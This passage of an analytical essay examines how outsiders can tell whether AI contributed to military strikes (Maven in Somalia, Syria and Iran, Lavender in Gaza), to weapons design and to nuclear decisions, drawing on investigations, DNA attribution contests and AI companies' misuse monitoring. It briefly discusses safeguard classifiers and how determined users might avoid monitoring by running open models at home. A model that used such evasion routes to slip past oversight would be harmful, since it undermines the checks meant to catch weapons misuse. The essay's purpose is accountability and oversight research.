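| Somalia, 2017–2019 | Monitors counted 153 strikes and attributed them to the United States | The military had AI there; nothing about individual strikes | About 8 years | A journalist's book |
| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | A survivor described the strike within weeks of a well-known American raid | Software spotted the vehicle that a commander then attacked | Over 6 years | The same book |
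| Gaza, from October 2023 | Immediate | Software proposed targets; its exact function is in dispute | Weeks to months | Unnamed officers and the military itself |
| Iraq, February 2024 | The United States announced the strikes and later admitted a civilian death | AI helped find targets that night; unknown for the fatal strike | Same month | A military official |
| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Detected the same day, attributed within two weeks | Accounts conflict | Unresolved after nine months | Mostly unnamed officials |

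### Project Maven and the strike at Barisha

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for AI in targeting. It began in 2017 with computer vision, software that picks out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on it at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that an officer can use the system to identify a target, choose the unit and weapon to attack it, and start the strike by clicking. Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

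In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, helicopters fired on a vehicle carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, called Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR what had happened, but the US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

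AI did not come up in that dispute. Its connection to the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the London-based monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) matches Manson's account to Barakat's. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. For more than six years, outsiders had known the place, the victims and the armed force responsible, but had no particular reason to ask about software.

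Manson's account, as Shabibi relays it, does not establish how the commander came to see the vehicle as a threat. Detecting a vehicle is different from judging it hostile, and a human observer who noticed the same vehicle might have prompted the same attack. So we know that AI contributed, but not whether anyone broke a norm on human judgment.

### A death the military admitted

The US military itself disclosed AI's role in its strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that month that Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi,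 a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it. His family had received a letter of condolence.

When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a CENTCOM spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the military cannot tell which strikes used AI, the lack of any indication is hardly evidence that this one did not.

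The second answer may be true. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, including many of the more than 1,000 that *The New York Times* obtained in 2022, and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. If the military keeps no record linking a strike to the software that supported it, it cannot check whether its own officers complied with a norm on human control, let alone prove to anyone else that they did. Better access for outsiders would not help much, because the files would lack that record.

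That gap may be narrowing. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image analysis, said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. An investigator could use such a label only if it stayed with a target through every later step, up to the order to attack.

### What the Somalia figures can support

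According to Manson, Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at a base from which American special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Shabibi published the comparison in *The Intercept* as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises its figures. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

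| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. Shabibi notes that one would expect more strikes from a programme meant to find more targets and attack them faster.

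But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that American forces there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more extensively. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI.

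To separate the causes, a researcher would have to compare strikes that used AI with strikes from the same period that did not. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Airwars found that roughly one strike in five harmed civilians, and two hypothetical explanations would both produce about that rate. In the first, AI doubles the share of strikes that harm civilians from 14% to 28%, and the military uses it in 40% of strikes. In the second, AI makes no difference, and looser rules raise the share from 14% to 20% whether or not a strike used AI. A list of the strikes that used AI would let researchers tell the two apart, because the rates with and without AI would be 28% and 14% under the first explanation and equal under the second.

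Reports on Maven's accuracy do not resolve the matter either. Manson writes that the earliest models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. However, the developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, where it may have done better. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests looser supervision but is not a measurement.

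The missing data also weaken the case for AI. Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Palantir told Airwars and *The Intercept* that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. If that is right, the Pentagon could support the claim by releasing the same list of strikes.

### Gaza: officers' accounts and the military's reply

In Gaza, outsiders learned about the software much sooner, because people who had used it talked to reporters during the war. According to Just Security, the Israeli military also boasted early in the war that its "target factory" was working around the clock and had completed more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day. Just over two months into the war, Israel had attacked roughly 25,000 targets, more than four times as many as in earlier wars in Gaza.

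The two best-known systems are the Gospel and Lavender. In late 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the Gospel used machine learning to propose targets, mainly buildings, so quickly that a former officer compared it to a "mass assassination factory". In April 2024 the two outlets published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, which rated people by their apparent links to Hamas and other armed groups and at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

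One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names on the list in about five working weeks. The officers also said that a check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

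The military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It also maintains that its systems improve precision. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes Yuval Abraham, the journalist who conducted the interviews, as saying that AI let Israel achieve the effects of carpet bombing without losing the legitimacy of an assault based on data.

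The officers' accounts deserve considerable weight, because several people described the same practice and their statements reflect badly on themselves. But six officers' accounts cannot establish what a whole army did, and the remark about 20 seconds concerned one stage of the war. The disagreement may also be partly about words. If software gives a man a high score and an officer approves him as a target in seconds, the military's claim that a person identified the target and the officer's claim that he added nothing can both be true. Records of how often officers rejected a name would help show how much control people had.

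Nobody has shown how many of Gaza's dead would have lived without these systems. The speed of the bombing depended on AI, political decisions, and how many civilian deaths commanders would accept for each target. As in Somalia, several changes came at once. The interviews are therefore better evidence that a norm of careful human judgment gave way than that AI caused a particular number of deaths.

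### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once belonged to the adjoining Revolutionary Guard base. Teachers had just called parents to pick up their children because the war had begun. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials have given death tolls from 156 to more than 175.

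Iranian media reported the strike almost at once. Independent checks took longer because Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out. On 7 March President Trump said Iran had done it. The next day an Iranian news agency published a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the investigative group Bellingcat also identified a Tomahawk. Only the United States was using Tomahawks in this war, so the weapon was a strong clue to who was responsible.

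On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. CENTCOM had prepared the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as a military target. By then, satellite images showed play areas painted on the asphalt, a separate wall and three public entrances. Attribution came 11 days after the strike, but the government had not formally accepted it.

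AI was suspected from the beginning, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing in public about limits on the use of Claude. The investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error. Unnamed officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable. CENTCOM and the Pentagon declined to comment. On the same day, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video briefing that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react.

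A week later, Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gave a fuller version of the explanation that humans were at fault, based on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that analysts had built over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers should have checked the site again in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but the sources did not know whether anyone had. On this account, more use of AI might have saved the children.

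Others kept repeating the original suspicion. In May an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, stated that an AI target recognition error had reportedly killed more than 160 civilians. The entry, *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's views, and no official inquiry had published such a finding. Klare's article from the same month called AI's role unclear, but it also gave a version of CENTCOM's preliminary assessment in which the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. That version is hard to reconcile with a list that people had compiled over decades.

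Anthropic, which made the language model, could not settle the matter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not have access and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He still thought the military had obeyed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that nobody can know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the model was used. Amodei may have meant only that a person formally approved the strike, which is a safe assumption about a Tomahawk launch but does not show whether that person examined the target.

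The government had still not given its own account. The inquiry's findings had reached CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. In late June Trump said of the attack, "I don't think it was us." By contrast, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

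Insiders supplied further details in the summer. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the information had not reached the people who developed targets (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A former employee of the Pentagon's civilian protection office said the office had stopped work on updating the list of protected sites when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

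The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a later CNN report based on three sources. They said that the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets had repeatedly warned that intelligence was out of date and needed rechecking, and that officials had ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it, the opposite of the failure many critics had assumed.

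In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. A Russian-language summary by Калинин (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий*, names Maven as the system. The headline of another summary, Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, went well beyond this, because the Pentagon had published nothing and its officials had listed AI as one of several causes.

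A few days earlier, on 17 September, a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council had concluded that the United States aimed at the school building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, and found that the two strikes killed at least 178 civilians, as The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports. The United States could have aimed at the Minab school building, as the mission found, even if the officers mistakenly believed it was military.

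Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the Pentagon's report had been almost finished for months by October, but that Hegseth's advisers told staff it would not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November. In early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

### Why the accounts of Minab remain unresolved

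The explanations that blame humans and those that blame AI conflict less than their headlines suggest, because decision-support software affects a strike through the person who reads the screen. An officer who trusts an outdated entry without checking it has made a human error and has also relied too much on the system. The person who decides which warnings users can dismiss, and how easily, contributes to both problems. Asking whether humans or AI were to blame is therefore a poor way to frame an inquiry, although it suits people on either side who want to protect their reputations.

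Asking whether the military used AI at all is also probably no longer useful. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, so it was probably involved in the strike on the school. Its role could have ranged from displaying a target that analysts had entered long before to recommending the school for attack. As AI becomes part of nearly every strike, outsiders will learn less from knowing that it was used and will need to know what it did.

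Outsiders cannot tell from the damage whether AI targeting software contributed to a mistaken strike, because people have made similar mistakes without it. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had supplied faulty targeting data based on old maps and military planners assumed that someone had verified the site.

The speed of strikes is only indirect evidence of how carefully people reviewed the targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and analysts had prepared many of the targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how long an officer had to consider each one. Yet former officials told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the systems had mostly performed as programmed, while the people behind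 them may have been unable to keep up. In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

So far, the uncertainty has not hurt Maven. While the inquiry into Minab was still open, the Pentagon gave the programme long-term status, which is meant to secure its funding and spread its use across the armed forces. The war has been unpopular at home, but voters may object to its cost or its failure without caring how officers chose targets.

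### Judging the strike instead of the software

Perhaps outsiders can judge a strike by its effects alone, since a state is responsible for an unlawful strike whatever software it used. Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the problem at Minab is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. She worries that blaming the technology would excuse the institution. The timeline gives this view some support, because the UN mission found grounds for a war crime within seven months, while AI's role was still unclear after nine months.

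Besides an attack's effects, the law considers whether the attackers took the feasible precautions it requires, which depends on what they knew and what they could have checked. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness. The software's role matters here because ignoring repeated warnings about old data, as CNN's sources describe, looks far more reckless than trusting a database that gave no warning.

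Bo adds that military planners can choose which data such a platform uses, and that it can flag old data and prompt further checks. Configuring it badly could itself breach the duty to take precautions. To prove such a breach, investigators would need the settings and a record of what users saw. Another article from Just Security finds no clear standard for measuring whether the use of AI in targeting meets that duty, so even complete records might not settle the question.

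Judging strikes by their effects also leaves many careless ones without legal consequences. Crootof points out that criminal liability requires someone to have acted wilfully, and that a state owes nothing under the law of state responsibility unless it committed a wrongful act. A government accused of a careless strike can reply that accidents happen in war. Crootof wants civilians harmed by accidents to be compensated without proof of a crime, which would give armies a reason to be careful even where AI's role stays secret.

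Her proposal would still miss most violations of a norm on human control. Suppose officers approved 30% of 13,000 strikes without really examining the target, and that 1% of those approvals led to visible civilian harm. (The percentages are invented.) Outsiders who judged only effects would investigate 39 of these strikes and overlook the other 3,861. They would also investigate strikes that went wrong despite careful checks. An army could therefore abandon human judgment almost entirely and be investigated only for the strikes that visibly harmed civilians.

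Someone who values human control only as a way to protect civilians might not mind careless approval of those 3,861 strikes, since they did no unlawful harm. But careless approval makes harm more likely in each strike, and this increase is visible only across many strikes. To detect it, researchers would have to compare rates of harm, as Airwars tried to do in Somalia, and they would lack the same information. People who think a human should take responsibility for every killing would consider a hasty approval wrong even if the target turned out to be legitimate, and researchers could not detect that wrong from the strike's effects.

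A treaty on autonomous weapons might not fill the gap because the definition in the UN talks, as Shabibi notes, leaves out programs like Maven that only recommend targets.

An older case suggests that governments can establish the software's role when they want to. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crootof attributes the attack largely to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew attacked it despite evidence to the contrary. Investigators could compare the crew's memories with data recorded by the ship's computers, and the Pentagon released a version of its inquiry within seven weeks.

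## AI in weapons design and in leaders' decisions

When the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, investigators knew that the ship's computers had played a part and could read the data the computers had stored. They would not have that knowledge or data to start from if someone used AI to design a weapon or prepare a president's briefing. Outsiders may not learn that there is anything to investigate until the weapon turns up or the president acts, and even then they see the result but not how AI contributed to it.

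### What a finished weapon reveals

Design software produces information, which people then turn into a weapon by ordinary means. An AI model might suggest a design, rule out an approach that would fail or explain why an experiment went wrong. The makers could have arrived at the same weapon with help from a textbook, an older simulation program or an experienced colleague. AI may also help them plan the work or buy equipment, which does not change the weapon itself. Investigators can often trace a captured weapon's parts to a supplier, but they usually cannot tell where its makers got their ideas.

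Biology is a partial exception, because an engineered organism carries its design in its DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a digital sequence, as the natural place for a safeguard, because that is where a design must become a physical molecule, whatever tool produced it. Suppliers can screen orders before filling them, but they have often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can help produce unfamiliar sequences with the same function. Better screening would catch more of these orders, but it still wouldn't check whether AI had helped design them.

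The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons however they are designed, so establishing a violation often doesn't require knowing whether AI helped. AI's role matters for the narrower norm against seeking or giving AI help with weapons design, which people can break without building anything. Knowing that role also helps prevention, because a developer that never learns its model contributed to a weapon has less reason to fix the model before someone else uses it the same way.

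### Tracing an engineered organism

Genetic engineering attribution uses an organism's DNA to identify the laboratory that probably designed it. In *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, Lewis, Jordan and colleagues (2020) explain that engineers can usually reach the same result in many ways, and that their training, habits and resources influence which they choose. Together, these choices form a "methodological signature". An algorithm learns the signatures from sequences of known origin, then ranks the laboratories likely to have designed a new sequence.

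Researchers have mostly tested the method on plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes and that they share openly through the Addgene repository. A 2018 program identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. Two years later, *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reported 70% accuracy in distinguishing between more than 1,300 laboratories.

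A public contest in 2020 improved on this. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that 299 teams trained programs on about 63,000 plasmids and then had to identify the source of 11,351 others. The winner's first guess was right for 81.9% of them, and the right answer was among its first ten guesses for 94.9%. Investigators could also use the method to clear suspects, because a combination of the four prizewinning programs narrowed 1,314 possible sources to 177 with 99% confidence that the right one was included.

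A real investigation would be harder, because the laboratories in Addgene had not tried to hide. A secret weapons laboratory would probably not be in the data. The contest grouped laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into a single "unknown" category, so the best possible result for a newcomer would be "unknown". Lewis and colleagues add that an attacker could imitate another laboratory's signature, and that whoever designed an organism may not be the one who released it. If investigators used the method on a natural pathogen, they could wrongly attribute it to an engineer.

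Mistakes matter more when investigators cannot tell how likely they are. The winning program's first guess was wrong for about 2,050 of the test plasmids, and in many of those cases it would have pointed to an innocent laboratory. Crook and colleagues found that, for three of the four prizewinning programs, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A government deciding whether to retaliate would therefore need other evidence too. Still, Lewis and colleagues point out that even a skilled attacker would have to work to disguise the source and could not be certain the disguise had worked.

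These programs learn to distinguish between laboratories, not between design tools, so a correct match does not show whether the laboratory used AI. AI could also make matching harder, because laboratories that accepted the same program's suggestions might start to produce similar sequences. However, the program might also leave recognisable patterns of its own. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) proposes watermarks that would carry over from AI-written DNA into the resulting proteins, but they would reveal AI use only if the model added them.

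The American military research agency DARPA has also focused on origins. From March to July 2026, it ran a contest for tools that can determine whether a biological threat arose naturally, escaped by accident or was deliberately engineered. *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) puts the prizes at $180,000. Such tools would improve detection and attribution but would still not establish AI's role.

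### What AI companies have reported

The company that runs an AI model can observe a request for help with a weapon before anyone has built it. So far, companies have published more about what their models could do than about who has asked for such help. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution for biology and chemistry with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted on their own tests and did not claim to have found a customer planning to make a weapon.

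The misuse reports that OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 and early 2026 dealt mostly with hacking, fraud and covert propaganda. They described particular operations in detail, but gave no comparable account of anyone using a model to develop a mass-casualty weapon. Perhaps few people tried, or the safeguards stopped them early. But a company might also keep quiet about a serious attempt because the details could help others evade its safeguards and the news could embarrass it.

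Anthropic did describe part of its monitoring in August 2025, when it presented a classifier (a program that sorts text) developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to recognise dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. On artificial test questions, it caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real conversations, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

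A count of flagged conversations would be hard to interpret even if the classifier very rarely made mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 10 million conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 real attempts. If the company published only the total, outsiders would greatly overestimate the number of attempts.

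Police have sometimes revealed more about individual users. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings. Investigators learned of his use of ChatGPT from records of his questions, not from the wreckage, and they looked only because there had been an explosion.

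Companies cannot report on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note that users can also modify such models, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain. They see little prospect of restrictions, because almost all Chinese models are open and the US government has encouraged open American models.

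People who most want to hide also have the most reason to run a model at home. Suppose that 100 people want help with a weapon, and 80 of them use a company's service while the other 20 run a model at home. If the company notices 90% of those using its service, it detects 72 of the 100. But if only the 20 at home have the skill to succeed, it detects none of the people who could make the weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive questions on biology, it made its own model harder to misuse, but it may also have given determined users another reason to use a different one.

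### What the leaders promised

A leader's use of AI raises a different problem, because outsiders know who made the decision but cannot see how the leader made it. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The Chinese government published nearly the same words.

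The month before, the Biden administration had issued a memorandum that forbade using AI to get around existing procedures for nuclear launches. China had resisted making a public declaration until the agreement, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the agreement as an example of how rivals could manage risks responsibly, but he did not suggest that it had stopped anything. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

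Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader and less firm promise after President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne quotes him as saying in a television interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", but it mentions no written agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called at the meeting for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules.

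Commitments on human control differ in scope as well as form. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Herbert Lin, 2025) is the source for the American and British policies in the table.

| Commitment | What humans are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Published policy |
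| Britain, 2022 | The country's nuclear weapons, at the political level | Published policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements by both governments |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command systems in general | Non-binding resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Major military actions | Bessent's spoken account |

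If software alone judged whether missiles were incoming and a president then decided how to respond, this would probably break the American policy of 2022, because judging the warning helps inform the decision. It would not clearly break the 2024 statement. Bessent cited no agreed text for the 2026 promise, so either government could deny a violation by describing the promise differently.

The two countries might at least be able to raise such suspicions privately. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel would not help either government check the other's answers.

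### Checking a procedure from outside

Lin describes a fully automated system that processes satellite and radar data and gives a confident recommendation to the national leader, who has no other information. This system would still satisfy a promise to keep a human "in the loop".

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1%. If officers with a separate and equally reliable source also report an attack, the chance rises to about 91%. But if the officers are only reading the same system's screen, the chance stays at about 1%, even though outsiders would see a human report in both cases.

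In November 1979, an American nuclear command computer raised a false alarm after someone loaded a training tape into it. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data an attack would produce. Someone had to check information other than the sensor data to see that the warning was false.

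Inspectors could not easily check whether a government preserves that kind of independent judgment. Lin points out that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and that a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that even highly intrusive inspections could not verify limits on AI in nuclear command. Reading the code would also not show whether officers question its output.

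Outsiders have some partial signs. Published doctrine shows what officers are supposed to do, and departures from it can produce complaints inside the organisation. Exercises show which units take part and how fast orders move, though a quick order may reflect good preparation rather than automation. Procurement records can show what a military buys. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University reported more than 300 AI-related contracts among some 66,000 Chinese military purchase records. But a contract rarely shows how officers use the product, and the most sensitive purchases stay secret. Testimony can be more direct, as when the commander of US nuclear forces called AI "now integral" to interpreting data.

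Public documents may offer another clue. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study, scores government texts for signs of AI writing. One example, an announcement of DARPA's contest to trace pathogens, scored 0.66. Such scores could show AI spreading through ministries, but an agency might use AI to draft its publicity and not in operational decisions, or the reverse.

An older automated system shows how long such a procedure can stay hidden. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Once switched on in a crisis, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command. Years of satellite surveillance did not reveal the system, and it became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the American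 analyst Bruce Blair had spoken to people who knew about it.

### Advice and the sense of responsibility

AI may also change how responsible leaders feel for their decisions. Law and the ethics of war require leaders to refrain from going to war unless strict conditions are met, such as having a just cause and no less harmful way to achieve it. The political theorist Toni Erskine argues that leaders who rely on AI for these judgments may come to believe, wrongly, that part of this duty of restraint no longer lies with them. She calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility. A leader affected by it could sincerely endorse the norm of restraint and still comply with it less.

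Erskine's second worry is that AI adds false certainty. Whether an enemy is about to attack is a matter of judgment, but a precise forecast can make it look settled. Raven Sentry, an experimental American system in Afghanistan, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with about 70% accuracy. That may be accurate enough to put a base on alert, but it is a weak basis for starting a war in anticipatory self-defence.

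In the formal models, misplaced responsibility would lower m, the moral cost of a violation. This is serious for hidden conduct, because only m restrains a violator who does not expect to be caught. The die-roll experiments support this mechanism, since people cheated more when they acted through a machine, but the stakes were only a few cents.

Leaders could shift responsibility long before AI existed. The American and British governments blamed faulty intelligence for their claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. But human advisers can object or resign. AI could also encourage restraint if it showed a leader the likely casualties or an option the advisers had missed. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how leaders use AI, and nobody has measured this in a real decision to go to war.

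If Erskine is right, a leader whose war went badly might want the public to know that AI had recommended it. Establishing AI's role would then be easy, but doing so might reduce the reputational damage rather than add to it. Erskine and a colleague have also argued that states which leave more of their deliberation to AI may become worse at institutional learning, and so respond less to criticism from abroad. In that case, even if outsiders fully exposed a violation, the exposure would do less to change a government's behaviour.

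### Reasons to comply without being watched

These problems matter less if governments want to keep humans in charge anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that this was true of the 2024 statement. It was not a formal agreement, and neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had already decided it was a good idea. In the formal models, the gain from breaking the norm (G) would then be zero or negative, and governments would comply even if observability were zero.

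A leader who let a machine decide on nuclear use would give up power over the most important decision in the country and could die because of a software error. Even the Soviet Union kept a crew in Perimeter's bunker, and former insiders have said that planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody had seriously proposed handing the decision to a machine. He recommends that governments limit the risks of their own AI through self-restraint, for example by preferring uses where people have time to review the output and a clear right answer to test it against.

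A government that understands why keeping control serves its own interests can assume that the same is true for its rival, so it need not automate merely because it cannot inspect the rival's computers.

But self-interest protects the final decision better than the steps before it. AI that interprets warnings or prepares options can save minutes, which matter to a leader who fears losing missiles on the ground. Governments also have much to gain from AI that threatens other countries' forces. Lin gives the example of finding an enemy's submarines, which could make a first strike more tempting. Each side would benefit if the other gave up such a capability, but neither could verify that the other had done so.

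If self-interest explains the restraint so far, we can learn little from the record about how strong the norm is. If future systems misread warnings less often than officers do, some leaders might see an advantage in leaving more of the decision to those systems. The norm would then have to restrain leaders against their own interests for the first time.

Governments could reduce that temptation in ways that others can see, even if their software and their leaders' use of it stay secret. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch before an incoming strike arrived, so a false warning would be less dangerous. Silos put a president under pressure to decide within minutes, and other countries can count them by satellite.

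## Measured rule-breaking where civilian AI use is restricted

Outsiders cannot count how often officers approve targets without reviewing them or leaders rely on software. Some civilian rules on AI use are almost as hard to police, but conference organisers, lawyers and survey researchers have counted violations of them. Their figures give a rough idea of how many violators get caught and whether catching them changes what other people do.

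### Hidden text in conference papers

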